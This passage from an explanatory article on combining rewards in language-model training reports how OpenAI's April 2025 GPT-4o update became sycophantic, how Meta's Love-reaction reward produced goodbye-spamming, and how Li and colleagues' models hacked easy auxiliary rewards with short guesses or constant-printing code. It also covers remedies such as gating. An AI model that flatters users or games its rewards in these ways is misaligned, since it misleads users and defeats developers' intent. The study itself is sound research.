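Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove a general version of this in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. Weak optimisation makes a model more sycophantic if replies that endorse a user's false belief earn a higher average reward than replies that correct it. In the table, that happens above a weight of 0.4. Under stronger optimisation, the averages can mislead because a few agreeing replies with extremely high rewards may outweigh the rest. The effect nearly vanishes if the starting model almost always corrects the user, because there are then few agreeing replies to reinforce. Best-of-n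 behaves similarly, so keeping the generator fixed does not avoid the problem.

### Changes that pass alone and fail together

OpenAI said that each change in the April update had looked beneficial on its own. The company usually tests many small adjustments separately, combines them into one model and then evaluates that model for release.

Changes can each pass testing separately and still fail in combination. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the candid reply starts with a lead of 0.20, and that the thumbs signal reduces it by 0.10, the memory changes by 0.07 and the fresher data by 0.06. Any one change leaves the candid reply at least 0.10 ahead, and any two leave it at least 0.03 ahead, but all three together put the flattering reply ahead by 0.03. Only an evaluation of all three changes together could have caught the problem, and it would have had to measure sycophancy.

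OpenAI had no sycophancy evaluation among its release checks. The results of its offline tests, which cover mathematics, coding, chat and personality, generally looked good. Its safety tests mostly concerned harm by malicious users. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) point out that OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

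Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. The company released it anyway because trial users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. Accounts differ on how clear the testers' warning was. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in its hands-on testing. But employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had objected to the model's excessive validation and had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

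### A test with the same flaw as the reward

The trial was an *A/B test*, in which a company gives different versions of a product to different users and compares the results. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the new version's replies and were more likely to come back to it daily.

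Such an A/B test can catch a reward model that wrongly predicts what people like. If a generator learned to send strings of exclamation marks, as Blenderbot did, users would rate it badly. But when users like a reply that is bad for them, the reward model can predict their approval perfectly, and the test will confirm the prediction. A model that had learned to get thumbs-up ratings through flattery would probably do well in this test.

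The complaints that followed the release can be consistent with the trial, because an average can rise while some people strongly dislike the change. Flattery may also please people in a single reply but annoy them after a few days.

Meta has published a direct test of user approval as a reward. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which of Meta AI's replies would get a "Love" reaction, a heart that users can add to a message. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that differed only in the weight on predicted Love reactions. All three had weights of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety.

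| Weight on Love | Love reactions | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Only about one reply in 1,000 got a heart at baseline, so the 28% rise adds about 28 hearts per 100,000 replies. The 9.7% rise is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 19%. Han and colleagues say in their introduction that the gains came "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", which is hard to reconcile with a 16% drop in helpfulness in the version that gained 28%.

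The model had learned to say goodbye because people often leave a heart (a Love reaction) as they end a conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. At the highest weight, the model kept saying goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. This version won the A/B test when judged only by Love reactions. The researchers found the fault by reading the replies.

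In Meta's experiment, as in Echo-N1, each reward had its own set of prompts, so the helpfulness model did not score the replies that earned Love rewards. Han and colleagues suggest using helpfulness as a gate, rewarding predicted Love only when helpfulness is high, but they did not test this. They also did not measure sycophancy, although the trained models' tone became more positive.

The habits a model learns from an approval reward depend on how people give their approval. Both of Meta's Love-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline and tended to end conversations, but OpenAI's testers complained that GPT-4o did too much to keep people talking.

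### How much the thumbs signal explains

OpenAI has not published the weights, the formula that combined its signals, or an *ablation*, which would repeat the training without the thumbs signal and compare the results. OpenAI says only that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and likely amplified the shift. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that people inside the company reached a firmer conclusion, that staff had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked.

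In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) infers that OpenAI trained a separate reward model to predict thumbs ratings and that this model was too easy to exploit. He argues that reinforcement learning always optimizes the simplest of several rewards. An extra compliment is certainly easier to produce than a better answer, but "always" is too strong, since weights and gates also affect what the generator learns.

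The thumbs signal may not have been the whole cause. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, these included the March version that OpenAI restored, so some of the behaviour was older than the April update. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, from 29 April, also presents thumbs feedback as an ordinary part of how the company teaches its models, whereas its May account calls the feedback an additional reward. Both could be true if OpenAI had previously used the feedback differently. Georgetown Law's brief also quotes an OpenAI model designer who said the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects.

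ChatGPT's memory may also have contributed. OpenAI says that memory sometimes worsens sycophancy but that the company has no evidence of a broad effect. Later research makes a broader effect more plausible. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models messages that invited wrongful agreement, such as approval of a false claim. Putting a profile of the user directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. Earlier conversation that revealed a persona also raised the rate, even when the persona belonged to someone else. The study used synthetic users and does not show what ChatGPT's memory did in April 2025.

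Bhattacharjee and colleagues also complicate the idea that people simply like agreement. They compared preferred and rejected replies in three sets of human judgements. The second column gives the share of pairs in which the preferred reply was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable. The third gives the same difference for invalid moral or interpersonal claims, where agreement would usually be wrong.

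| Source of judgements | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowdworkers) | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena (users of a public site) | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | +1.5 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and much of it occurs where agreeing is right. But Chatbot Arena's voters, the closest of the three groups to ChatGPT's users, favoured agreement most strongly on claims that should have been challenged. Lambert quotes OpenAI co-founder John Schulman as saying that sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and judges the reply. Users who give thumbs ratings are always judging replies to their own prompts.

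### Criticism and promised changes

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that it was concerning for OpenAI to deploy a model whose goals so clearly differed from those the company wanted. OpenAI's published guidelines, the Model Spec, already discouraged sycophancy. Some people in the AI industry suspected that OpenAI had made the model flattering on purpose. Lambert disagrees and attributes the flattery to an error in training and evaluation, in which OpenAI trusted its many favourable measurements over its testers' impressions.

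OpenAI promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early and explain even small updates. According to Georgetown Law, by July 2025 the company had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification.

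In its first account, OpenAI also said it would weight long-term user satisfaction heavily. This might reduce replies that please users at first but annoy them later. But if the company measured satisfaction by whether people return, the April model would have scored well, since trial users came back to it more often.

### Making sycophancy a reward signal of its own

For GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, OpenAI scored replies for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a sycophancy score of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o, 0.052 for GPT-5's standard model and 0.040 for its reasoning model (lower is better). In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies from the standard model were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. The GPT-4o used for comparison is a later version than the one OpenAI withdrew in April.

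These are large improvements, though the card doesn't give the new signal's weight. If the same grader supplied both the reward and the test scores, the test would miss the same problems as the reward, and subtler flattery could go undetected. In an October addendum, OpenAI added a separate evaluation set for emotional reliance.

A penalty within a weighted sum also only moves the tipping point. In the invented example, a sycophancy signal that lowers the flattering reply's total by 0.3 would raise the tipping point for the thumbs weight from 0.4 to 1.0. Shapira and colleagues instead derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from making a model more sycophantic than it was at the start. This penalty depends on the rest of the reward, so developers would need to recalculate it whenever they added a signal.

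Penalising all agreement would be a mistake, because users are often right. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that reducing users' influence on a model can make the model less reliable if it also stops responding to good reasons, although the paper's experiments are preliminary.

The primary reward may not be a dependable check either. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested public reward models on questions where they had favoured the right answer, and measured how often they stopped favouring it when the user suggested a wrong one. The rate ranged from 12% to 87%, depending on the reward model and the questions. When the researchers tried to remove this bias from inside the models, most rates fell, but one rose from 76% to 89%.

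OpenAI still cared about user approval after these changes. Some users found GPT-5 cold, and in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with people, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

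## Correctness and brevity: experiments that vary the weights

OpenAI has not published the weights behind the April 2025 update, so outsiders cannot repeat the training with different ones. Li and colleagues ran that kind of experiment with simpler rewards. They trained language models on two rewards, a hard one for solving a problem and an easy one for a trait such as brevity, and compared ways of combining them. Under most of the rules they tried, the models earned the easy reward and largely stopped solving the problems, in some cases even when the easy reward had only a tenth of the weight.

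### Two rewards, one hard and one easy

The main experiments used Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, and a set of difficult maths problems. The *primary reward* was 1 if the final answer matched the answer key and 0 otherwise. Each run added one of two *auxiliary rewards*:

- *Brevity* was 1 if the reply had fewer than 200 tokens (words or parts of words).
- *Negative answer* was 1 if the final answer was below zero.

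Developers often want brevity, and some correct solutions are short. The negative-answer reward imitates a flaw in an automatic grader. Only about 5% of the problems have a negative answer, so a model can rarely earn both this reward and the one for correctness.

Each model trained for 500 steps of GRPO, with no KL penalty and a limit of 512 tokens per reply. The table shows the share of new problems each model then solved within four attempts.

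| Training reward | Brevity, 1.7B | Brevity, 4B | Negative answer, 1.7B | Negative answer, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.140 | 0.076 | 0.140 | 0.076 |
| Correctness alone | 0.481 | 0.634 | 0.481 | 0.634 |
| Equal sum | 0.138 | 0.220 | 0.026 | 0.041 |
| Sum with weights 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.202 | 0.213 | 0.040 | 0.616 |
| Minimum of the two | 0.142 | 0.219 | 0.387 | 0.051 |
| Gate on correctness | 0.453 | 0.581 | 0.494 | 0.632 |

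With equal weights on correctness and brevity, both models learned to answer in about nine tokens, which is enough for a guess but too short to show any working. The smaller model guessed correctly 12% of the time. Allowing it four attempts raised that only to 14%, presumably because it kept making similar guesses. The untrained models scored about as low, but their replies averaged more than 475 tokens, so many probably hit the limit before reaching an answer. Models trained on correctness alone are therefore a fairer comparison.

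The weights of 0.9 and 0.1 failed for both models when the auxiliary reward was for brevity. When it was for negative answers, they worked for the 4B model but not for the 1.7B model, which made almost every answer negative. Li and colleagues then tried auxiliary weights from 0.1 to 0.5, but none lower, on the smaller model. Lower weights delayed the collapse, but every run ended with nearly 100% negative answers and an accuracy of 2% to 3%, compared with 31% when correctness was the only reward.

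The 4B model's good result might not have lasted either. A 30-billion-parameter model, trained with equal weights on correctness and negative answers, did about as well as one trained on correctness alone for most of its run, but then its accuracy fell to 4%.

The same thing happened with code. The primary reward was for passing all the tests, and the auxiliary reward was for finishing within 3 milliseconds, which no correct program did. With equal weights, the 1.7B model solved none of the new problems, compared with 32.5% when only correctness was rewarded. Many of its programs printed a constant without reading the input.

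Not every run collapsed, though. When Li and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with equal weights on correctness and brevity, it learned to fit its reasoning within the 128-token limit. Its accuracy was around 55% to 62%, compared with 77% when trained on correctness alone. The gate did only slightly better, at 63%.

### Why the easier reward wins

Li and colleagues prove that a collapse must eventually happen in a simplified model of training. The model has one prompt, and the generator chooses among three behaviours:

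- The *null* behaviour earns neither reward.
- The *easy* behaviour always earns the auxiliary reward, and with probability η it earns the primary reward too.
- The *hard* behaviour earns both rewards with probability η. Otherwise it earns the primary reward alone with probability ρ, and nothing the rest of the time.

η measures how compatible the two rewards are, and ρ measures how often a serious attempt succeeds. The theorem assumes that both are below 1 and that the combination is *symmetric*, meaning that swapping the two rewards leaves the total unchanged. One success must give a higher total than none, and two must give at least as high a total as one. Under these conditions, GRPO's average update drives the probability of the easy behaviour towards 1, whatever the step size or the generator's starting point.

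The proof begins with the average reward. Both behaviours have the same chance η of earning everything. The rest of the time, the easy one is certain of a single success and the hard one is not, so the easy behaviour leads by

(1 − η) × (1 − ρ) × (reward for one success − reward for none)

Suppose η is 0.1, ρ is 0.9 and the combined reward is the average of the two rewards. The easy behaviour then earns 0.55 on average and the hard one 0.505. A reply's *advantage* is its reward after GRPO rescales it within the group. The advantage never falls when the reply's own reward rises, so even this small lead gives the easy behaviour the higher average advantage at every stage of training.

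The hard behaviour can still grow at first, because behaviours that the generator samples more often get more updates. In a simulation that started with 45% hard and 5% easy behaviour, the hard behaviour initially grew, so a developer who checked early would have seen the model improving. The easy behaviour later overtook it and reached 99% at step 10,235.

Whether the collapse counts as reward hacking depends on what the developer wants. Suppose the true goal is a weighted sum, with weight w_P on the primary reward and w_A on the auxiliary one. The collapse is hacking only if ρ × w_P is greater than w_A. With true weights of 0.9 and 0.1, that means any ρ above 0.11. If the developer valued brevity as much as correctness, the easy behaviour would be the right one to learn.

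The theorem doesn't account for sampling noise, and it guarantees its result only eventually, which took a million steps in one simulated case. It also doesn't cover unequal weights or the minimum, so the evidence against those comes from the experiments. The minimum fails for a different reason, which is that a long, correct solution gets no reward, so a bare guess that is right one time in eight can be the surest way to earn one.

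A KL penalty did not solve the problem. With a coefficient of 0.01, the 1.7B model still collapsed under equal weights. With a coefficient of 1, it hardly learned anything, and its accuracy stayed at about 7%.

### Why a small weight may not protect

GRPO can cancel the effect of a small weight on the auxiliary reward, such as 0.1, when it divides by the group's standard deviation. This happens, for example, when none of a group's eight replies solves the problem, one brief reply earns the auxiliary weight w, and the other seven earn nothing.

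1. The group average is w/8.
2. The brief reply is 7w/8 above the average, and each of the others is w/8 below it.
3. The variance is [(7w/8)² + 7 × (w/8)²] / 8 = 7w²/64, so the standard deviation is √7 × w/8.
4. The brief reply's advantage is (7w/8) / (√7 × w/8) = √7, or about 2.65.

The weight w cancels, so the advantage is the same whether w is 0.5, 0.1 or 0.001. A single correct reply among seven failures would also get an advantage of 2.65, so in that update a brief guess at a problem that none of the replies solved counts as much as a correct solution.

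The weight has an effect only when a group contains both kinds of success. The table uses weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and the remaining replies in each group score zero.

| Replies that earn a reward | Advantage of the brief, wrong reply | Advantage of the long, correct reply |
|---|---|---|
| One brief and wrong | 2.65 | – |
| One long and correct | – | 2.65 |
| One of each | −0.08 | 2.63 |

Groups without a correct reply are common early in training. The untrained 1.7B model solved 14% of new problems in four attempts, so it could solve at most 28% in eight. If the training problems are about as hard, at least 72% of its first groups contained no correct reply. The untrained 4B model solved even fewer problems within the token limit, so a lack of correct replies alone does not explain why the same weights worked for it. The 4B model may have learned to solve problems before it found the shortcut.

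Li and colleagues also simulated how small the auxiliary weight must be when no reply can earn both rewards. The table gives the largest safe ratio of the auxiliary weight to the primary weight.

| Success rate of the hard behaviour (ρ) | Starting with 85% hard behaviour | Starting with 60% easy behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.21 | 0 |

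A value of 1 means any auxiliary weight below the primary weight is safe, and a value of 0 means even a ratio of 0.001 failed. When ρ was 0.2 or less, a ratio of 0.001 failed from both starting points. A training set usually mixes easy and hard problems, so a weight that is safe for most can still fail on the hardest.

A variant called Dr. GRPO makes the weight matter again by not dividing by the standard deviation. The lone brief reply's advantage is then 7w/8, so it shrinks with w. In the simplified model, Dr. GRPO ends with the hard behaviour whenever the ratio of the weights is below ρ. But Li and colleagues report training language models with Dr. GRPO only under equal weights, and it collapsed there too. It would have been useful to test Dr. GRPO with a small weight as well.

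### Making the easy reward conditional

Li and colleagues' own remedy, *trust-anchored gating*, uses the gate described earlier. They call the reward that comes first the *anchor*. With several auxiliary rewards, the formula is

combined reward = anchor × (1 + λ₁ × auxiliary₁ + λ₂ × auxiliary₂ + …) / (1 + λ₁ + λ₂ + …)

When correctness is the anchor, the brief reply in the group where no reply solves the problem gets 0 like the other seven, so GRPO makes no update. More generally, a reply that meets only an auxiliary criterion is always among the lowest-scoring in its group, so it can never get a positive advantage.

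In the simplified model, the gate reverses the theorem's result, so the hard behaviour wins for any positive λ, provided it sometimes succeeds and the two rewards are not perfectly compatible. The exact value of λ also mattered little in training. As λ varied from 0.25 to 4, the 1.7B model's accuracy stayed between 25.4% and 28.2%, and differences of about 2 points could be noise.

The gate shortened the 1.7B model's replies by 33% and the 4B model's by 44%, compared with training on correctness alone. It also lowered accuracy on a single attempt, from 31.0% to 28.2% for the smaller model and from 50.3% to 43.8% for the larger one.

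The gate also didn't stop the smaller model from guessing. About 39% of its replies were brief and wrong, although the gate gives such replies no reward. One likely reason is that a model commits to a short reply before it is clear whether the answer will be right, so rewarding brief correct answers shortens the wrong ones too. Only 16.4% of its replies were both correct and brief, barely above the 15.4% from the 0.9 and 0.1 weights. On the 4B model, the gate reached 33.2%, well above the 20.7% from the next-best rule.

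### Choosing the anchor

A developer training a maths model already knows that correctness comes first. For less obvious cases, Li and colleagues propose a test. They train a copy of the starting model on each reward alone for 300 steps, measure how far each copy has moved from the original, and choose the reward that moved its copy least. They reason that a reward that can be earned by a shortcut will pull the model towards strange replies that it hardly ever wrote before.

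They measure the distance with the KL divergence, using replies from the trained copy. If a copy writes a strange new kind of reply 5% of the time, a divergence based on the starting model's replies can rise by only about 0.05, because the starting model almost never writes such replies, whereas a divergence based on the copy's own replies has no such limit.

The test selected correctness in every setting. For the 1.7B model, training on brevity alone moved the copy 12 times as far per token as training on correctness. The smallest ratio was 2.8, for the 4B model with negative answers.

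However, the test favours rewards for what the starting model already does. In the simplified model, the distance is the negative logarithm of the rewarded behaviour's starting probability. A reward for writing in complete sentences would hardly move a chat model, so the test could choose it over a reward for good advice. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a small movement does not show that a reward matches the true goal.

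### Rescaling each reward

Other researchers have tried to balance the rewards instead of ranking them. *MO-GRPO* does this by rescaling each reward. The paper calculates that if two rewards are unrelated, each one's correlation with the advantage equals its standard deviation divided by the total reward's. With standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, so the first reward has almost no effect on training. After rescaling, both correlations are 0.71.

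This worked well in a translation experiment. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. GPT-4o-mini then compared its translations with the untrained model's on both qualities.

| Training | Accuracy score | Readability score | Win rate against untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
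| None | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50.0% |
| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

Under GRPO, the model gradually avoided difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. One of its translations was a simplified English sentence, which scored 0.99 for readability.

In Li and colleagues' experiments, however, MO-GRPO collapsed as badly as an equal sum. The 1.7B model solved 15.1% of problems in four attempts when trained with a reward for brevity, and 3.3% with a reward for negative answers. Rescaling corrects for differences in the spread of rewards, but these rewards differed in how easy they were to earn.

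Rescaling can make matters worse, because it gives a rare success a larger advantage than a common one. In a group with four long correct replies, one brief wrong reply and three that earn nothing, an equal sum gives all five rewarded replies an advantage of 0.77. MO-GRPO gives the brief wrong reply 1.65 and each correct reply 0.62. A developer could lower the brevity weight, but would have to apply it after rescaling, which cancels any earlier weight.

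Li and colleagues' simulations suggest that MO-GRPO can preserve the hard behaviour when a model can often earn both rewards at once, depending on where the model starts. Li and colleagues also cite GDPO, which also rescales rewards separately, but report no results for it.

### Constraints and changing weights

A developer can set a target for one reward and let an algorithm adjust its weight, instead of choosing a fixed weight. Li and colleagues adapted a constrained method by Moskovitz and others, adding the auxiliary reward to correctness with a weight that starts at 0.5. The weight rises while fewer than half of the replies earn the auxiliary reward and falls once more than half do.

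The Qwen models passed the brevity target, and the brevity weight dropped to zero within about twenty steps. Training then continued on correctness alone, but the 1.7B model still finished with nine-token guesses and solved only 14.0% of problems in four attempts. By the time the weight fell, the model was presumably writing so few full solutions that GRPO had almost none to reinforce. A developer who waits for the collapse before lowering the weight may therefore be too late.

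This was a harsh test of constraints, because asking for negative answers half the time conflicts with correctness when only 5% of problems have one. A more natural constraint would require a minimum level of correctness and reward brevity as long as that level is met, but Li and colleagues do not report trying that. On the Llama models, the constrained method kept accuracy above 60% when brevity was the other goal, close to the gate's result.

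Another method, Rubric Dropout, ignores the auxiliary reward in a random half of the groups. It preserved the 4B model's accuracy with negative answers (48.8%, against 50.3% for correctness alone) but failed in the other three cases. Li and colleagues cite but do not test a proposal by Lu and others to learn the weights during training. Learned weights would have the same problem under GRPO, because in a group with no correct reply, the size of the weight makes no difference unless it is exactly zero.

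Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, train image generators with a separate target for each prompt rather than one global target, because some prompts allow much higher scores than others. They find the Pareto-optimal images for each prompt and train the generator to move its other images towards them. People preferred the results in nearly 80% of comparisons.

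Li and colleagues' adaptation of this method collapsed on maths problems because a brief wrong answer and a long correct one can both be Pareto-optimal. Each is better than the other on one reward, so the method treats them as equally good unless the group also contains an answer that is both brief and correct.

### Weights fitted to a trusted sample

A developer with some reliable judgements can fit the weights to them. In *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, Wang and colleagues tested how well this works when the reward is bad. A model answered multiple-choice science questions about pictures, and an artificial reward pointed to the wrong answer at a rate the researchers controlled. They used 200 questions with known answers to fit one weight for the model's own confidence and one for the reward.

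As the reward became less reliable, its fitted weight shrank. When the reward was right less than 40% of the time, about the rate for random guessing, the weight became negative, so a higher reward lowered an answer's combined score. When the researchers did not allow negative weights, the reward's weight fell to zero and accuracy returned to roughly what the model achieved without the reward.

These results concern choosing among replies from a fixed generator. Training is harder because it changes the replies being scored. In the researchers' maths experiment, the fitted weights varied with the model that wrote the candidate answers. The weights on the scores from Qwen3 and Phi-3.5 were 17.0 and 17.1 when Qwen3 wrote the answers, but 10.2 and 33.9 when Gemma wrote them. A developer who fitted weights before training would probably need to fit them again as the generator changed, much as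 Reflection AI recalibrated Beam's reward model every two weeks.

### A weighted sum in a search agent

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a book, describes a failure outside a controlled experiment. The model was an agent that searched for information to answer questions. Its reward was the five-term weighted sum mentioned earlier. One term scored correctness with F1, which measures how much an answer's wording overlaps with the reference answer's. Another rewarded answers that matched the retrieved text, and the other three penalised too many searches, repeated searches and malformed commands.

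After 500 training steps, the agent's answers exactly matched the reference for about 26.8% of new questions. By step 1,000, the training score had risen to about 0.50, but the share of exact matches had fallen to 19.9%. Training broke down around step 1,302, as replies grew long enough to hit the length limit. Verma doubled the limit, and the same breakdown occurred around step 1,416.

Verma concludes that the problem was the form of the reward, not the limit or the particular weights. The second run suggests that the limit was not the cause, but it provides little evidence about the weights. Testing those would require a comparison like Li and colleagues' sweep.

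Verma then replaced the weighted sum with a gradual gate:

reward = F1 + F1 × σ(F1) × (grounding reward − penalties)

Here the grounding reward is the term for matching the retrieved text, and the penalties already include their weights. The factor F1 × σ(F1) is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 for an F1 of 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect answer. Unlike a strict gate, this factor gives a partly correct answer some credit for good habits, so the agent can still learn from such answers.

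The gate also removes the penalties when an answer is wrong. An agent that makes twenty repeated searches and then fails receives no penalty for them, so it has little incentive to search efficiently on questions it cannot answer. Li and colleagues' gate avoids this problem because its auxiliary terms are all rewards.

Verma reports that the reward hacking stopped after the change, though this is one author's account of one agent. Verma also lists findings that support the extra terms. Training collapsed with F1 alone but not with the combined reward, and without rewards for good habits the agent called its search tool excessively. The chapter "The Per-Channel Idea That Failed" covers GDPO, which did less well in Verma's runs.

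### What changes in conversation

Li and colleagues' rewards are artificial, and almost all of them are easy to check. A reply is either correct or not, and either under the length limit or not. Conversational rewards usually come from learned models that give graded scores, so the scores for a group of eight replies will rarely take only two values.

The weight can still lose its effect. If eight replies have the same helpfulness score, their order depends only on approval, and GRPO enlarges the differences in approval however small its weight is. If the helpfulness scores differ slightly, the spread of each score matters as much as its weight, as in a ranker. A weight of 0.1 on approval can count for more than a weight of 0.9 on helpfulness if the approval scores vary more than nine times as much.

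Meta's experiment with Love reactions varied a weight on real conversational rewards. Helpfulness declined more gradually as the weight rose, and the model did not collapse into a single behaviour. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show why. For example, Meta used graded scores and separate prompts for each reward.

A gate would also be harder to build for conversation. The method assumes a single primary reward, and Li and colleagues leave cases with several primary rewards for future work. A companion chatbot may need to be both honest and kind, with neither clearly secondary. If the anchor is a graded score, the gate multiplies by it, which brings back the problem of DialogRPT's arbitrary constant.

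The anchor may also be wrong. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight public reward models on pairs of replies, one sound and one with a deliberate fault such as false authority or broken reasoning. The models gave the sound reply the higher score in 68% to 84% of pairs. When the fault was a missing caveat, one model scored the sound reply higher in only 21% of pairs. If a developer used that model's score as the anchor, an overconfident reply could pass the gate and get full credit for its brevity or charm.
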